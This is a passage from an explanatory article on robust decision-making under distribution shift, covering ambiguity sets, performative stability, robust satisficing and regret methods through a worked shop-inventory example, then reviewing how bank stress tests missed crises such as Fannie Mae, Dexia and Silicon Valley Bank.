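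The kind of shift helps explain such results. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 22 methods on seven real or constructed shifts, with over 86,000 configurations, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They separated changes in the inputs from changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs. For the shop, more rainy days would be a change in the inputs, and fewer customers on each rainy day would be a change in that relationship. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the method for dividing a drop in accuracy between these two kinds of change.

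Among 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, a changed relationship between inputs and outcome accounted for most of the drop in 87%. The ranking of methods differed from shift to shift, and the results of robust training depended heavily on its settings. In one case, adding a variable for how well people speak English helped more. Without it, a model trained on Californian census data to predict income was 81.7% accurate in California but only 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. With it, the model was 81.8% accurate in California and 79.7% accurate in Puerto Rico. A small amount of data from the new population also helped a good deal.

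Robust training outperforms ordinary training in some tests. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), KL-robust training improved results on shifted data by 36.1% over ordinary training, and Wasserstein-robust training by 24.0%. But ordinary training on data enlarged with synthetic examples from a generative model did better than KL-robust training. The paper suggests that KL sets are limited because they exclude outcomes absent from the training data, while Wasserstein sets may include outcomes that are too extreme.

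### When the decision moves the distribution

So far the true demand distribution has not depended on how much the shop orders. Suppose instead that emptier shelves put some customers off. Each unit by which the order falls short of 115 lowers every day's demand by half a unit. Ordering more than 115 does not raise demand.

The cautious shop prepares for demand 20 below its records and orders 100. Demand then drops by 7.5. The shop collects new records, builds the same kind of set around them, and orders 92.5. Demand drops again, and the next order is 88.75. The orders settle at 85, with demand 15 lower than at the start and an average profit of 600. At every step the shop earns at least the average profit it certified. At an order of 100, for instance, it certifies 580 and earns 675. Yet a shop that had kept ordering 115 would still earn 740. The shop's caution has caused much of the decline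 it was meant to guard against, while each new batch of records makes that caution look justified.

The order of 85 is a performatively stable point, meaning that it is the best response, given the set, to the data it generates. The performative optimum is the decision with the best result once its effect on the distribution is included. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) defines robust versions of both, using a Wasserstein set centred on data collected after each decision takes effect. One of its examples is a lender whose applicants adjust their finances to suit the scoring rule.

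Wang and colleagues look for the stable point, because finding the optimum requires knowing how the distribution would respond to decisions nobody has tried. Their methods repeatedly collect data, find the worst case and update the decision. They prove this converges if the loss is smooth and strongly curved and the distribution doesn't respond too strongly to the decisions. The theorem doesn't cover the shop, whose loss has straight pieces, but the shop's orders still converge because each round halves the remaining distance to 85. Wang and colleagues also bound the gap between the stable point and the optimum. For the shop, that gap is 140 a day.

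The distribution in a constraint can also depend on the decision. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems where a limit must hold with a given probability, such as selling out on at most one day in ten. A solution must satisfy the limit under the distribution it causes, and be the best choice that does under that same distribution. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adds time, so the distribution depends on its own past as well as on the decision. This would suit a shop whose lost customers return only gradually after it restocks.

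Another approach, used in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) for a class of quadratic problems, lets the radius depend on the decision. Its guarantee for new data still assumes one fixed true distribution, so it covers sampling error but not changes in the distribution caused by the decision.

The shop's records come from an order of 115, and demand responds by at most half a unit for each unit of change in the order, so an order of q should get a radius of r + 0.5 × |q − 115|. The certificate for 100 then falls from 720 − 10r to 645 − 10r, while the certificate for 115 stays at 740 − 10r. The shop now has a reason to stay with the order that produced its data. But it cannot estimate the figure of one half from records collected at a single order. It would have to vary its order on purpose and see how demand responds.

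## Designing decisions that fail gradually

For a Wasserstein set, the steepest slope of the loss limits how much the expected loss can rise beyond the radius, but the shop learns that limit only after choosing an order. Several methods build the limit into the problem, so that the decision maker chooses partly by how slowly results get worse.

### Putting a limit on the slope

The idea began in robust optimization without probabilities. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, give the example of a communication network. Keeping delays short during every conceivable surge would cost too much, but losing the surge traffic completely would be unacceptable. The sensible design has normal delays for everyday traffic and longer but controlled delays for surges.

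They therefore treat the uncertainty set as the normal range of the uncertain quantity. Inside the range, the decision must satisfy every constraint. Outside it, the violation may grow, but only in proportion to the distance from the range:

$$\text{violation}(x,a)\;\le\; s\cdot \mathrm{dist}(a,U)\quad\text{for every possible } a$$

Here U is the normal range and s is the largest slope the decision maker will accept. Ben-Tal and colleagues call this the comprehensive robust counterpart. When s is infinite, it reduces to ordinary robust optimization.

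Suppose a truck may carry 12 tonnes, and a pallet weighs between 0.8 and 1.2 tonnes. If the truck carries x pallets of weight a, the constraint is a × x ≤ 12. Under ordinary robust optimization, the operator loads 10 pallets, which weigh 12 tonnes in the worst case. If a batch arrives at 2 tonnes a pallet, the truck carries 20 tonnes, 8 over the limit. A slope limit of 8 means the overload can grow by at most 8 tonnes for each tonne a pallet weighs above 1.2, so the operator loads 8 pallets. The same batch then puts the truck only 4 tonnes over, but the truck carries two fewer pallets on every ordinary trip.

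The load of 8 pallets follows from a theorem that Ben-Tal and colleagues prove for constraints that are linear in the uncertain quantity. The rule splits into two conditions, ordinary robustness inside the normal range and a cap on how fast the left-hand side can grow. Each extra tonne per pallet adds x tonnes to the load, so the cap is x ≤ 8. A load of 9 pallets would satisfy the slope limit at first but break it once pallets weighed more than 2.4 tonnes.

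If no pallet can weigh more than 2 tonnes, that breach never happens and the operator can load 9.2 pallets' worth of goods. *Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* (Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) allows for such a limit by controlling violations only within a second, larger set. It also extends the method to nonlinear constraints and other ways of measuring distance.

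Instead of fixing the slope in advance, Ben-Tal and colleagues also let the solver choose it, with a penalty that the decision maker sets for each unit of slope. The slope can differ between uncertain quantities, for example between domestic and international traffic on the network. When each constraint is a single inequality and the normal range is a box, the problem remains an ordinary convex program.

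### The same rule for moment sets

In the distributional version, an ambiguity set replaces the normal range. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (2020) measures how far a distribution is from the set by comparing means and covariances rather than whole distributions.

With the shop's moment set, an order of 115 certifies an average profit of at least 720 a day. If mean demand fell to 70 with the same standard deviation, the worst average profit would be 449, a drop of about 9 for each unit of lost demand. If the shop accepts a drop of at most 8 per unit for means down to 70, the best whole-number order is 103. This lowers the certificate to 706 but raises the worst average profit at a mean of 70 to 466.

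That is 17 a day more than an order of 115 guarantees at a mean of 70. The shop gives up 14 a day on its records, because an order of 103 earns 726 there instead of 740. A much gentler slope would cost a lot more, because a lost customer usually means a lost sale of 10 at any sensible order.

*Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (Li and Xing, 2022) keeps an ordinary moment set but uses the data to choose a core set of outcomes. The decision maker gets an allowance that grows with the outcome's expected distance from this core, so a distribution that puts probability on remote outcomes, as Scarf's worst cases do, has less influence on the decision.

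*Globalized distributionally robust optimization with multi core sets* (2024) uses several cores, which suits data with more than one peak. In one test on new data, scored by the average of the worst losses (lower is better), the multi-core method scored −210.3, while two ordinary moment-based methods scored 15.5 and −175.4. However, the plain sample average and an ordinary Wasserstein set both scored −208.6. Most of the gain over the moment-based methods therefore came from correcting overly cautious moment sets, and little came from protection beyond what the sample data alone provided.

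### Setting a target and no radius

All of these methods still need a set. In 2023 Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed robust satisficing, which does without one. The term "satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. The decision maker names a target τ for average profit and solves

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge 0}\; k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{profit}(x,\xi)]\;\ge\;\tau-k\,d(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for every } P$$

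where d is a distance from the nominal distribution. If the nominal distribution is right, the decision meets the target. If it is wrong, the shortfall is at most k for each unit of distance. The smallest k that works for a given decision is its fragility, and the method picks the least fragile decision.

For KL divergence, the worst case over all distributions has the same exponential form as before, and the condition becomes

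$$-k\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[e^{-\text{profit}/k}\right]\ge\tau$$

The shop can solve this for different targets:

| Target | Least fragile order | Average profit on the records | Fragility per unit of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 110 | 740 | 269 |
| 650 | 94 | 696 | 92 |

With a target of 700, an order of 115 has a fragility of about 305, so moving to 110 makes the shop less fragile without lowering its average profit on the records. A target of 740, the best average on the records, is impossible because worst-case profit near the records falls with the square root of the divergence. That curve drops so steeply at first that no straight line starting at 740 stays below it.

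The Wasserstein distance gives a less useful answer. For a target of 700, every order from about 104 to 113 has the same fragility, 9.46. A distribution with no customers on eight days out of ten determines this value. Because the slope has to hold for every distribution, the least fragile orders can depend on a disaster that nobody is planning for.

### The case for targets

Advocates of satisficing argue that people find a target easier to specify than a radius. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) gives the example of patients with type 1 diabetes, who choose an insulin dose after estimating the carbohydrates in a meal. The estimates are often wrong, and a robust method would need a set of plausible distributions for the errors, which is hard to work out. But patients and doctors already use a range of safe blood glucose levels, which supplies the target.

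Saday and colleagues also point out that satisficing uses no ambiguity set, so the true distribution can't fall outside one. In their small example, the robust method finds the satisficing choice if its radius exactly matches the true shift, and picks something worse if the radius is too small or too large.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) similarly argues that a satisficing decision gives up some performance on the training data but does better on the new distribution than a robust decision whose ambiguity set had to be very large to include that distribution.

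There is some evidence for this. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) cites tests on well-known prediction datasets where satisficing generally outperformed robust optimization, with cross-validation used to choose the satisficing target and the robust radius. In the paper's own portfolio study, satisficing improved significantly on methods that trust an estimated distribution, including Markowitz's mean-variance approach. Those methods have no protection against errors in that estimate, so the portfolio study does not show whether a target is better than a radius.

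A shift still affects decisions made without an ambiguity set. Saday and colleagues note that even the least fragile action is guaranteed only the target minus its fragility times the size of the shift, and that no method can keep its total shortfall small under every possible shift.

### Which radius each target corresponds to

Kurtz and van Parys argue that satisficing is usually robust optimization with a target to set instead of a radius. For the shop, a KL radius of 0.15 and a satisficing target of 700 both give an order of 110. A target of 650 gives the same order as a radius of about 0.54.

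A plot of one decision's worst-case cost against the radius shows why. The curve rises, but each extra unit of radius adds less cost than the one before. The target and the slope define a straight line that starts at the target cost and must never fall below the curve. The satisficing decision allows the flattest such line, and that line touches the decision's curve at some radius.

Suppose another decision had a lower worst-case cost at the radius where the line touches the curve. Mixing a little of it into the satisficing decision would lower the curve at that radius, so the line could be flatter. This contradicts the assumption that the line was already the flattest, so the satisficing decision must be the best robust decision at that radius.

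The formal proof gives each radius a multiplier. The multipliers add up to one, and only radii where the line touches the curve can have a positive multiplier. If the cost is strictly concave in the uncertain quantity, the line touches the curve at a single radius, and every satisficing solution is a robust solution at that radius. If the cost is concave but not strictly, Kurtz and van Parys prove that at least one satisficing solution is robust. Both results require a convex distance and decisions that can be mixed.

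Two of their examples show what happens when these conditions fail. In the first, there are only three options, with worst-case costs at radius r of

- 2r for option A
- 1 + r for option B
- about 0.5 + 1.77r for option C

Option A is the best robust choice up to a radius of 1, and B is best beyond it, so C is never best. But satisficing with a target cost of 0.5 picks C, because B misses the target even when the prediction is right, and C's cost rises more slowly with the radius than A's. If the decision maker could mix the options, an equal mixture of A and B would cost 0.5 + 1.12r. That mixture beats C at every radius and is the robust choice at a radius of about 0.75.

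In the second example, the cost is (x − 1)² + r. The only robust choice is x = 1. With a target cost of 0.25, every x from 0.5 to 1.5 meets the target, and the cost rises with r at the same rate for each, so satisficing ranks them equally.

*From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves the same kind of equivalence for a seller who designs a price scheme without knowing how buyers' valuations are distributed. Each radius has a matching revenue target, though finding that target is hard.

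If the two methods choose from the same family of decisions, satisficing's better scores after cross-validation need another explanation. The candidate targets may have covered the good part of the family more finely than the candidate radii did, or the problem may have violated one of the theorem's conditions. Targets still have a practical advantage, because a manager who can't judge a radius may know exactly what profit the business needs.

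A satisficing problem can also have no solution. For example, Kurtz and van Parys consider a planner who places a hub, with a loss that grows with the square of the distance to customers. If customers could live arbitrarily far away, no finite slope is enough. A penalty that grows as fast as the loss can avoid this, and Ramachandra and colleagues pair quadratic losses with quadratic penalties.

### Regret against someone who knows the radius

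Kurtz and van Parys propose a method of their own, globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO). They compare a decision with the one that somebody would choose who knew the right radius r but not the distribution:

$$A(x,r)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,\xi)]-\min_{x'}\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x',\xi)]$$

GARO then finds the decision and the smallest α for which A(x, r) ≤ α φ(r) at every radius in a chosen interval. The function φ sets how fast the gap may grow with the radius. If φ is constant, the same limit on the gap applies at every radius.

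For the shop, we use KL radii from 0 to 0.5 and a constant φ. The best possible certificate is 740 at radius 0 and 604 at radius 0.5.

| Order | Average on the records | Certificate at radius 0.5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 740 | 586 | 18 |
| 107 | 734 | 597 | 7 |
| 96 | 704 | 604 | 36 |

If the right radius is at most 0.5, an order of 107 does at most 7 a day worse than the order the shop would place if it knew that radius. The shop doesn't have to choose a radius, but it does have to decide that 0.5 is the largest that matters.

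Ordinary regret also takes very favourable distributions into account. Kurtz and van Parys give a hub example where minimizing ordinary regret leads to a location whose worst case, at every radius, is worse than that of the location chosen using the plain prediction. GARO compares worst cases at each radius, so a chance of unusually good conditions can't pull the decision toward them.

GARO is also useful when the amount of noise in the data is unknown, for example when an unknown share of the records contains typos. It can keep the decision's loss within a factor of 1 + α of the guarantee available to someone who knew the noise level. For estimating a quantity, α is at most 1, which reproduces a result Oleg Lepskii published in 1993.

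α is not small in every problem, and sometimes no constant α exists. If customers can live anywhere on an infinite line, for example, the gap for any fixed hub grows without limit. In such cases, Kurtz and van Parys let φ grow like (1 + r)^q, with q at least 2. The resulting guarantee is useful for small errors but very loose for large ones.

GARO takes more computation because the solver needs the best robust cost at many radii. If every decision's worst-case cost varies linearly with the radius and φ is constant, the solver needs the best robust cost only at the two ends of the interval.

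### A test on purchasing costs

Kurtz and van Parys tested the methods on a problem where a buyer chooses quantities of 50 items with uncertain costs to reach a required total weight at the lowest cost. For each of 25 combinations of weights and data, they simulated 5,000 lists of costs, used 80% to build the decision and kept 20% for testing. The uncertainty sets contained lists of costs, not distributions, and each set was an ellipsoid around the average list.

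The best robust decisions came from small ambiguity sets. With normally distributed costs, the sets that gave good trade-offs between average and worst cost had radii up to about 12% of the radius needed to contain 99% of the training lists. These sets contained none of the training or test lists, so their certificates were useless.

The number of items explains this. When distance is measured in units of the data's spread, a typical list of 50 normally distributed costs has a squared distance of about 50 from the average. The 99% set reaches about 76, while a set small enough to give a good decision, at 12% of that, reaches only about 9. Almost every list lies far from the average, so the smaller set contains almost no data.

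| Simulated costs | GARO | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | With q of 0.5 or more, a better trade-off between average and worst cost than the other methods | Similar costs, but sensitive to the target |
| Normal, with expensive items varying less | Worst costs close to the best of any method; with q of 1 or more, a lower average than the decision that trusts the prediction | Also a lower average than that decision, but higher worst costs than GARO |
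| Heavy-tailed | Good average cost and, with q of 0.5 or more, a good 90th percentile; worst costs higher than most methods with q of 1 or more | Among the best worst costs, but a much higher average and a poor 90th percentile |

GARO also gave tighter guarantees than satisficing across nearly all the normally distributed test lists. On those lists it took about six seconds per problem, while the other methods took about one second or less. Kurtz and van Parys had chosen each method's settings by its worst-case performance in preliminary runs. All the data were simulated and came from one type of problem, so the ranking may not hold for real prices. The heavy-tailed results are still a reason for caution, because the value of q that gave the best averages there also gave some of the highest worst costs.

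### Penalizing distance from several models

Economists reached a similar rule from the theory of preferences. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start with a decision maker who has a set Q of models, each with some substantive reason behind it, and who suspects that all of them are wrong. In its most tractable form, their criterion gives a decision x the value

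$$V(x)=\min_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(x,\xi)]+\lambda\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(P,q)\Big\}$$

where u is utility. Every distribution P is allowed, but each one pays a penalty for its divergence from the nearest model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the extra distributions as a "protective belt" around the models. The smaller λ is, the more the decision maker fears that the models are wrong.

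When λ is infinite, only the models themselves count, and the rule becomes the maximin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler. With a single model, it becomes a rule that Hansen and Sargent used earlier.

The shop can treat its ten records as one model and the same records lowered by 20 as another. Maximin over these two models gave an order of 100, with a floor of 580. With utility in money and λ = 269, the new rule gives an order of 90, with a value of 540. The shop can count on an average of at least 540 − 269 × d, where d is the KL divergence of true demand from the nearer model. The order is 10 units smaller because the new rule allows for error in both models.

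The formula lets the shop find the penalized worst case around each model separately and then take the lowest. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the general rule from axioms in two steps. If one option's penalized worst case is at least as good as another's around every model, the decision maker must rank it at least as high. Where the models disagree, the decision maker completes the ranking cautiously. The axioms justify the form of the penalty, but the decision maker still has to choose λ.

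### Targets for black-box forecasts

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, adapt satisficing to firms whose forecasts come from a machine-learning model that gives a single number with no measure of error. They score each past forecast by how far it was from the outcome. This score replaces the distance used in satisficing, and the firm looks for the decision with the smallest shortfall per unit of score.

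Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is a demand of 100 and the shop's target is a profit of 760. An order of 95 earns 760 if the forecast is right, and falls short by at most 9.5 for each unit of forecast error. If past forecast errors put tomorrow's demand within 30 of the forecast with 80% probability, the shop earns at least 760 − 285 = 475 with that probability. This guarantee covers one day's profit and assumes that tomorrow's forecast error resembles past ones.

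When only the objective is uncertain, and under standard convexity conditions, Zhao and colleagues prove that setting a target and setting a coverage level produce the same family of decisions. The fragility at a given target equals the rate at which the worst-case objective worsens as the matching set widens. Dividing it by the density of past scores at the edge of the set gives the rate at which the objective worsens as reliability increases. For example, if the fragility is 8 and 2% of past scores fall in each unit of width near the edge, one more percentage point of reliability widens the set by half a unit and worsens the worst-case objective by 4.

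In a simulated knapsack problem, decisions from their framework achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more utility than robust methods that build sets from similar past cases. They came close to matching decisions that trusted the forecast completely, so the benefit there was protection with little loss of utility. In a study of an online grocer, they found that improving the forecast should come first, and that rescaling errors with a second model could worsen results when that model was noisy.

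### Changes that the distance does not register

The slope is how much the guarantee falls per unit of distance between the true distribution and the shop's records, but the shop doesn't know that distance. With a target of 700 and an order of 110, the guarantee drops to 500, the amount the shop needs for rent and wages, at a KL divergence of 0.74. Whether that is reassuring depends on how likely such a shift is, the same question the shop faced when choosing a radius.

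The distance must also measure the kind of change that occurs. A KL guarantee no longer applies once demand takes a value missing from the records. The Wasserstein distance handles that case, but both distances compare only distributions of demand. Suppose a competitor forces the shop to cut its price from 10 to 7 and demand stays the same. Both distances are zero and the promised average is still 700, but an order of 110 now earns 452.

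Finally, using a slope limit assumes that a small violation is better than a large one. A truck 4 tonnes over its limit may only wear out its brakes faster. But if the route crosses a bridge that can bear 14 tonnes, 8 pallets of 2 tonnes each will bring it down, and so will 10. An operator who has to cross that bridge with such pallets should include 2 tonnes in the normal range and load 6.

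## Bank stress tests whose scenarios left out the crisis that came

The shop's first ambiguity set was a list of two distributions, and bank supervisors also protect against a short list. They describe one or more bad economic scenarios, estimate how much each bank would lose in them, and require the bank to hold enough capital to survive the worst. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors publish the scenarios, and banks sometimes fail soon afterwards, so anyone can compare the worst scenario with the crisis that came.

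### From a scenario to a capital requirement

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, identify four parts of any stress test. The exposures are the loans, securities and other positions that could lose value. The scenario is the shock. A model estimates the losses the shock would cause, and a measure of the outcome, usually capital, shows whether the bank would survive.

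The *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, set out a mild baseline and a "severely adverse" recession for 32 large banks. In the recession, share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters, unemployment climbs from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Interest rates on government debt also fall. The scenario sets quarterly paths for 28 variables until early 2029. Eight banks with large trading operations must also absorb a sudden market shock. Wolak (2026) reports in *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario* that, under the Fed's models, the banks would lose $708 billion and all 32 would stay above their minimum capital.

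The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) sets out how such a result becomes a requirement. The Fed divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, in which a corporate loan usually counts in full, most mortgages count at half their value and government bonds count as zero. On top of a fixed minimum, each bank needs a buffer of

$$\max\big(\text{largest projected fall in the ratio}+\text{four quarters of dividends},\;2.5\%\big)$$

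If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2.8 percentage points in the scenario, the projected fall in the 2024 test, and a year of dividends lowers it by another 0.5 points, the buffer is 3.3%. With the 4.5% minimum, the bank must hold a capital ratio of 7.8%, before any surcharge for the very largest banks.

The list is a tiny ambiguity set, and each member is a single path with no probabilities attached. No real crisis will follow all 28 paths, so the set's coverage is zero. The certificate can still hold if the real event costs the bank no more than the scenario did, just as a KL set's certificate can hold when the true distribution is continuous and therefore never in the set. It fails if the scenario is too mild, if the scenario omits a risk the bank is carrying, or if the loss model stops working in a crisis. Some tests have had more than one of these faults.

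### Scenarios milder than the crisis

Supervisors want scenarios that are severe yet plausible, and they usually judge plausibility by the past. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, checked how well this would have worked before 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each crisis, they used only earlier data to fit a simple equation that predicts a country's economic growth from its own recent growth. Their stress scenario was the largest past shortfall of growth below the equation's prediction. They applied that shock a year before the crisis and compared the resulting fall in growth with the actual fall.

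| Crises | Number | Share in which the test was milder than the event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007 and 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of average growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of average growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

A shop that sets its radius to the largest past change in demand is using much the same rule. The sample contains only crises, so the 67% is how often the rule failed when protection was needed, not how often it fails overall. Part of the gap also comes from the crises themselves, since failing banks cut their lending and deepen the recession, and the simple equations leave that out.

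The last two rows are awkward for supervisors because the tests did worst after good years, when the recent past contained few bad shocks and banks had the most time to prepare.

Real tests before 2007 had a similar record. Over a third of the countries in the sample published stress tests as part of an International Monetary Fund review between 2005 and the first half of 2007, and Alfaro and Drehmann report that the overwhelming majority concluded their banks were robust. On 19 August 2008 the IMF wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient" (quoted by Borio and colleagues). Iceland's three big banks collapsed that October.

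Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee or hold a large share of American mortgages. From the third quarter of 2002 until June 2008, OFHEO tied their capital requirements to a stress test. Each company had to hold enough to keep its capital positive through ten years of stress, plus 30% of that amount for management and operations risk. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines why the test did not work.

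OFHEO's stress test used the path of house prices in and around Texas from 1984 to 1993, when they fell by 11% from peak to trough. American house prices fell by 18% in the housing bust that followed. The Texas path also began with ten quarters of rising prices, just as new mortgages become more likely to default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

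The stress test was so lenient that it had little effect. From 2003 to 2007 it required Freddie Mac to hold less than 2% capital, while a cruder rule set by law already required between 3% and 4.5%.

Frame and colleagues do not treat the mild price path as proof of a bad test, because a scenario harsh enough that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could never fail might cost more, for instance through more expensive mortgages, than the stability is worth. An ambiguity set with a radius large enough to cover everything has the same problem. Given this tradeoff, a scenario that turned out too mild is weaker evidence against supervisors than a model that was wrong even under its own assumptions.

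### Loss models that stop working

OFHEO's model would have underpredicted defaults even with the right scenario. It predicted them from facts such as a loan's age and its size relative to the value of the house, and OFHEO estimated it from mortgages taken out between 1979 and 1997. The regulator never re-estimated it, even though lenders loosened their standards. To isolate this fault, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. At the end of 2007 it still predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. About 2% did, and the figure reached 2.5% in 2008.

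The relationships in the data had changed. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose initial loan was more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was less than 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the same model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006.

Frame and colleagues then reran the capital calculation for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the business, with one fault corrected at a time:

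| Version of the test | When it would have shown too little capital |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and OFHEO's house prices | Not by mid-2008 |
| Model updated each quarter, with credit scores, loan paperwork and local unemployment added; OFHEO's house prices | About a year before the rescue |
| The same updated model with the house prices that actually followed | End of 2006 |

The last row uses hindsight about prices, so no regulator could have produced it. The middle row needs only data that existed at the time, so freezing the model was the more avoidable mistake. OFHEO froze it because any significant change would have been slow and cumbersome. The law required full disclosure of the test, so the regulator had published every equation and parameter in the government's official journal.

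Regular updating doesn't remove the problem. Alfaro and Drehmann found that in 28 of their 43 crises, the equation describing earlier growth stopped holding around the time of the crisis, usually after it had begun. Their equations had one variable, while a supervisor's model may have hundreds of equations, all of which have to hold. Before August 2007, the rate at which banks lent to each other for three months was 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points above the expected overnight rate. The gap later passed 3 points, a figure that would have been rejected as implausible in 2006.

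### Risks that the tests left out

A harsher recession scenario would not have prepared banks for a different kind of shock. Nearly half of the crises that Alfaro and Drehmann studied began without the weak growth or volatility at home that a standard scenario assumes. In the four countries whose crises started in 2007, growth stayed at around 2.5% until half a year after the start. Some banks in these countries lost money on foreign assets, which a test built around a domestic recession may put under little stress.

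OFHEO's test also covered only mortgages already on the books and assumed no new business, so it left out the loans made in 2007 and 2008, which were the main cause of the two companies' failure. In the 1990s, policymakers had considered including future loans but decided against it, because they would have had to guess how many there would be and how risky.

European supervisors ran their tests during a crisis, when they could see where the danger was. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published results for 91 banks, seven of which fell below the threshold, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. The test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they planned to keep to maturity. By the end of November, depositors and lenders were withdrawing from Irish banks, and Ireland had agreed to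 an €85 billion rescue, including up to €35 billion for the banks. The Irish central bank ran its own test in March 2011 with much harsher estimates of loan losses, and found that four lenders needed another €24 billion.

The European Banking Authority, which replaced the committee, tested 90 banks in July 2011, and eight failed. Dexia, a French-Belgian lender, passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, against a threshold of 5%, but it had to be broken up in October. The test measured capital, so it could not show that Dexia was about to run out of cash. Dexia had paid for long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing the loans as worries about government debt spread.

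The stress tests before the American bank failures of March 2023 left out both the rise in interest rates and the banks that failed. The Fed's 2022 scenario was a deep recession in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Instead, the Fed raised its own rate by about 4.5 percentage points in the year to March 2023, and bonds that paid the old, low rates lost value. Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of such losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of capital, and accounting rules did not require it to deduct them from that capital. On 9 March its customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day and Signature Bank two days after that.

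Neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Signature was among the 33 banks in the Fed's 2022 stress test. Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly, and under the transition rules it would not have faced the test until 2024. Signature had no holding company, and the test applies to holding companies. But both banks would probably have passed the 2022 test on interest rates, because rates fell in that scenario and bonds do not lose value when rates fall.

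### Tests run after a crisis has begun

Borio and colleagues conclude from this record that stress tests are poor at early warning but can be good tools for managing a crisis. Once a crisis has started, the main risks are often apparent. If property loans caused the trouble, supervisors can stress them further without having to persuade anyone that the scenario is plausible. The 14 low-growth crises in Alfaro and Drehmann's table fit this view, since the scenario was severe enough in 64% of them.

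Their best example is the American test of February 2009, which covered the 19 largest banks. Yuen, in *Determining the Severity of Macroeconomic Stress Scenarios*, cites research by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that investors already knew which banks were short of capital but were surprised by the size of the gaps. Frame and colleagues give another reason people believed the results. A bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately could get it from the Treasury, so supervisors were freer to announce bad news.

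The European tests of 2010 and 2011 had no comparable common fund behind them, and their supervisors left a government default out of the scenarios while investors were openly worrying about one. A test run during a crisis can therefore still miss the event people fear if the supervisor is unwilling to include it.

For calmer times, Alfaro and Drehmann suggest publishing results with a margin of error and treating them as the start of a discussion. They would look for scenarios in fast-growing products and in business lines where banks earn unusually large profits, since both could have pointed to some past crises. Structured mortgage products might have qualified before 2007, although most experts then thought these products moved risk to investors better able to bear it.

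### Starting from failure, and searching for the worst scenario

In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes that it has failed or lost a stated amount of capital, then works out which events could have caused this. The supervisor does not have to guess what kind of shock is coming. However, the test can produce a long list of far-fetched disasters unless someone ranks them by plausibility.

Thomas Breuer, Martin Jandačka, Klaus Rheinberger and Martin Summer proposed a way to rank them in 2009. They measure how far a scenario s lies from the expected one, μ, allowing for how much each variable normally moves and how the variables move together:

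$$d(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables, estimated from past data. The supervisor chooses a maximum distance k and searches for the scenario within it that costs the bank the most. If the loss is linear, with slopes c, one line of algebra shows that the largest loss is $k\sqrt{c^{\top}\Sigma c}$.

Take two invented banks. The loan bank loses $1 billion for each percentage point that unemployment rises and is indifferent to interest rates. The bond bank loses the same on unemployment, and another $2 billion for each point that interest rates rise. Both variables normally move by about 2 points, and their correlation is −0.5, because rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. With k = 3, each bank has its own worst scenario:

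| Scenario | Unemployment | Interest rates | Loan bank's loss | Bond bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for the loan bank | +6 points | −3 points | $6 billion | Zero |
| Worst for the bond bank | No change | +5.2 points | Zero | $10.4 billion |

The two scenarios are equally plausible by this measure. The worst one for the loan bank resembles the Fed's usual recession, and a supervisor who used only that scenario would conclude the bond bank was safe.

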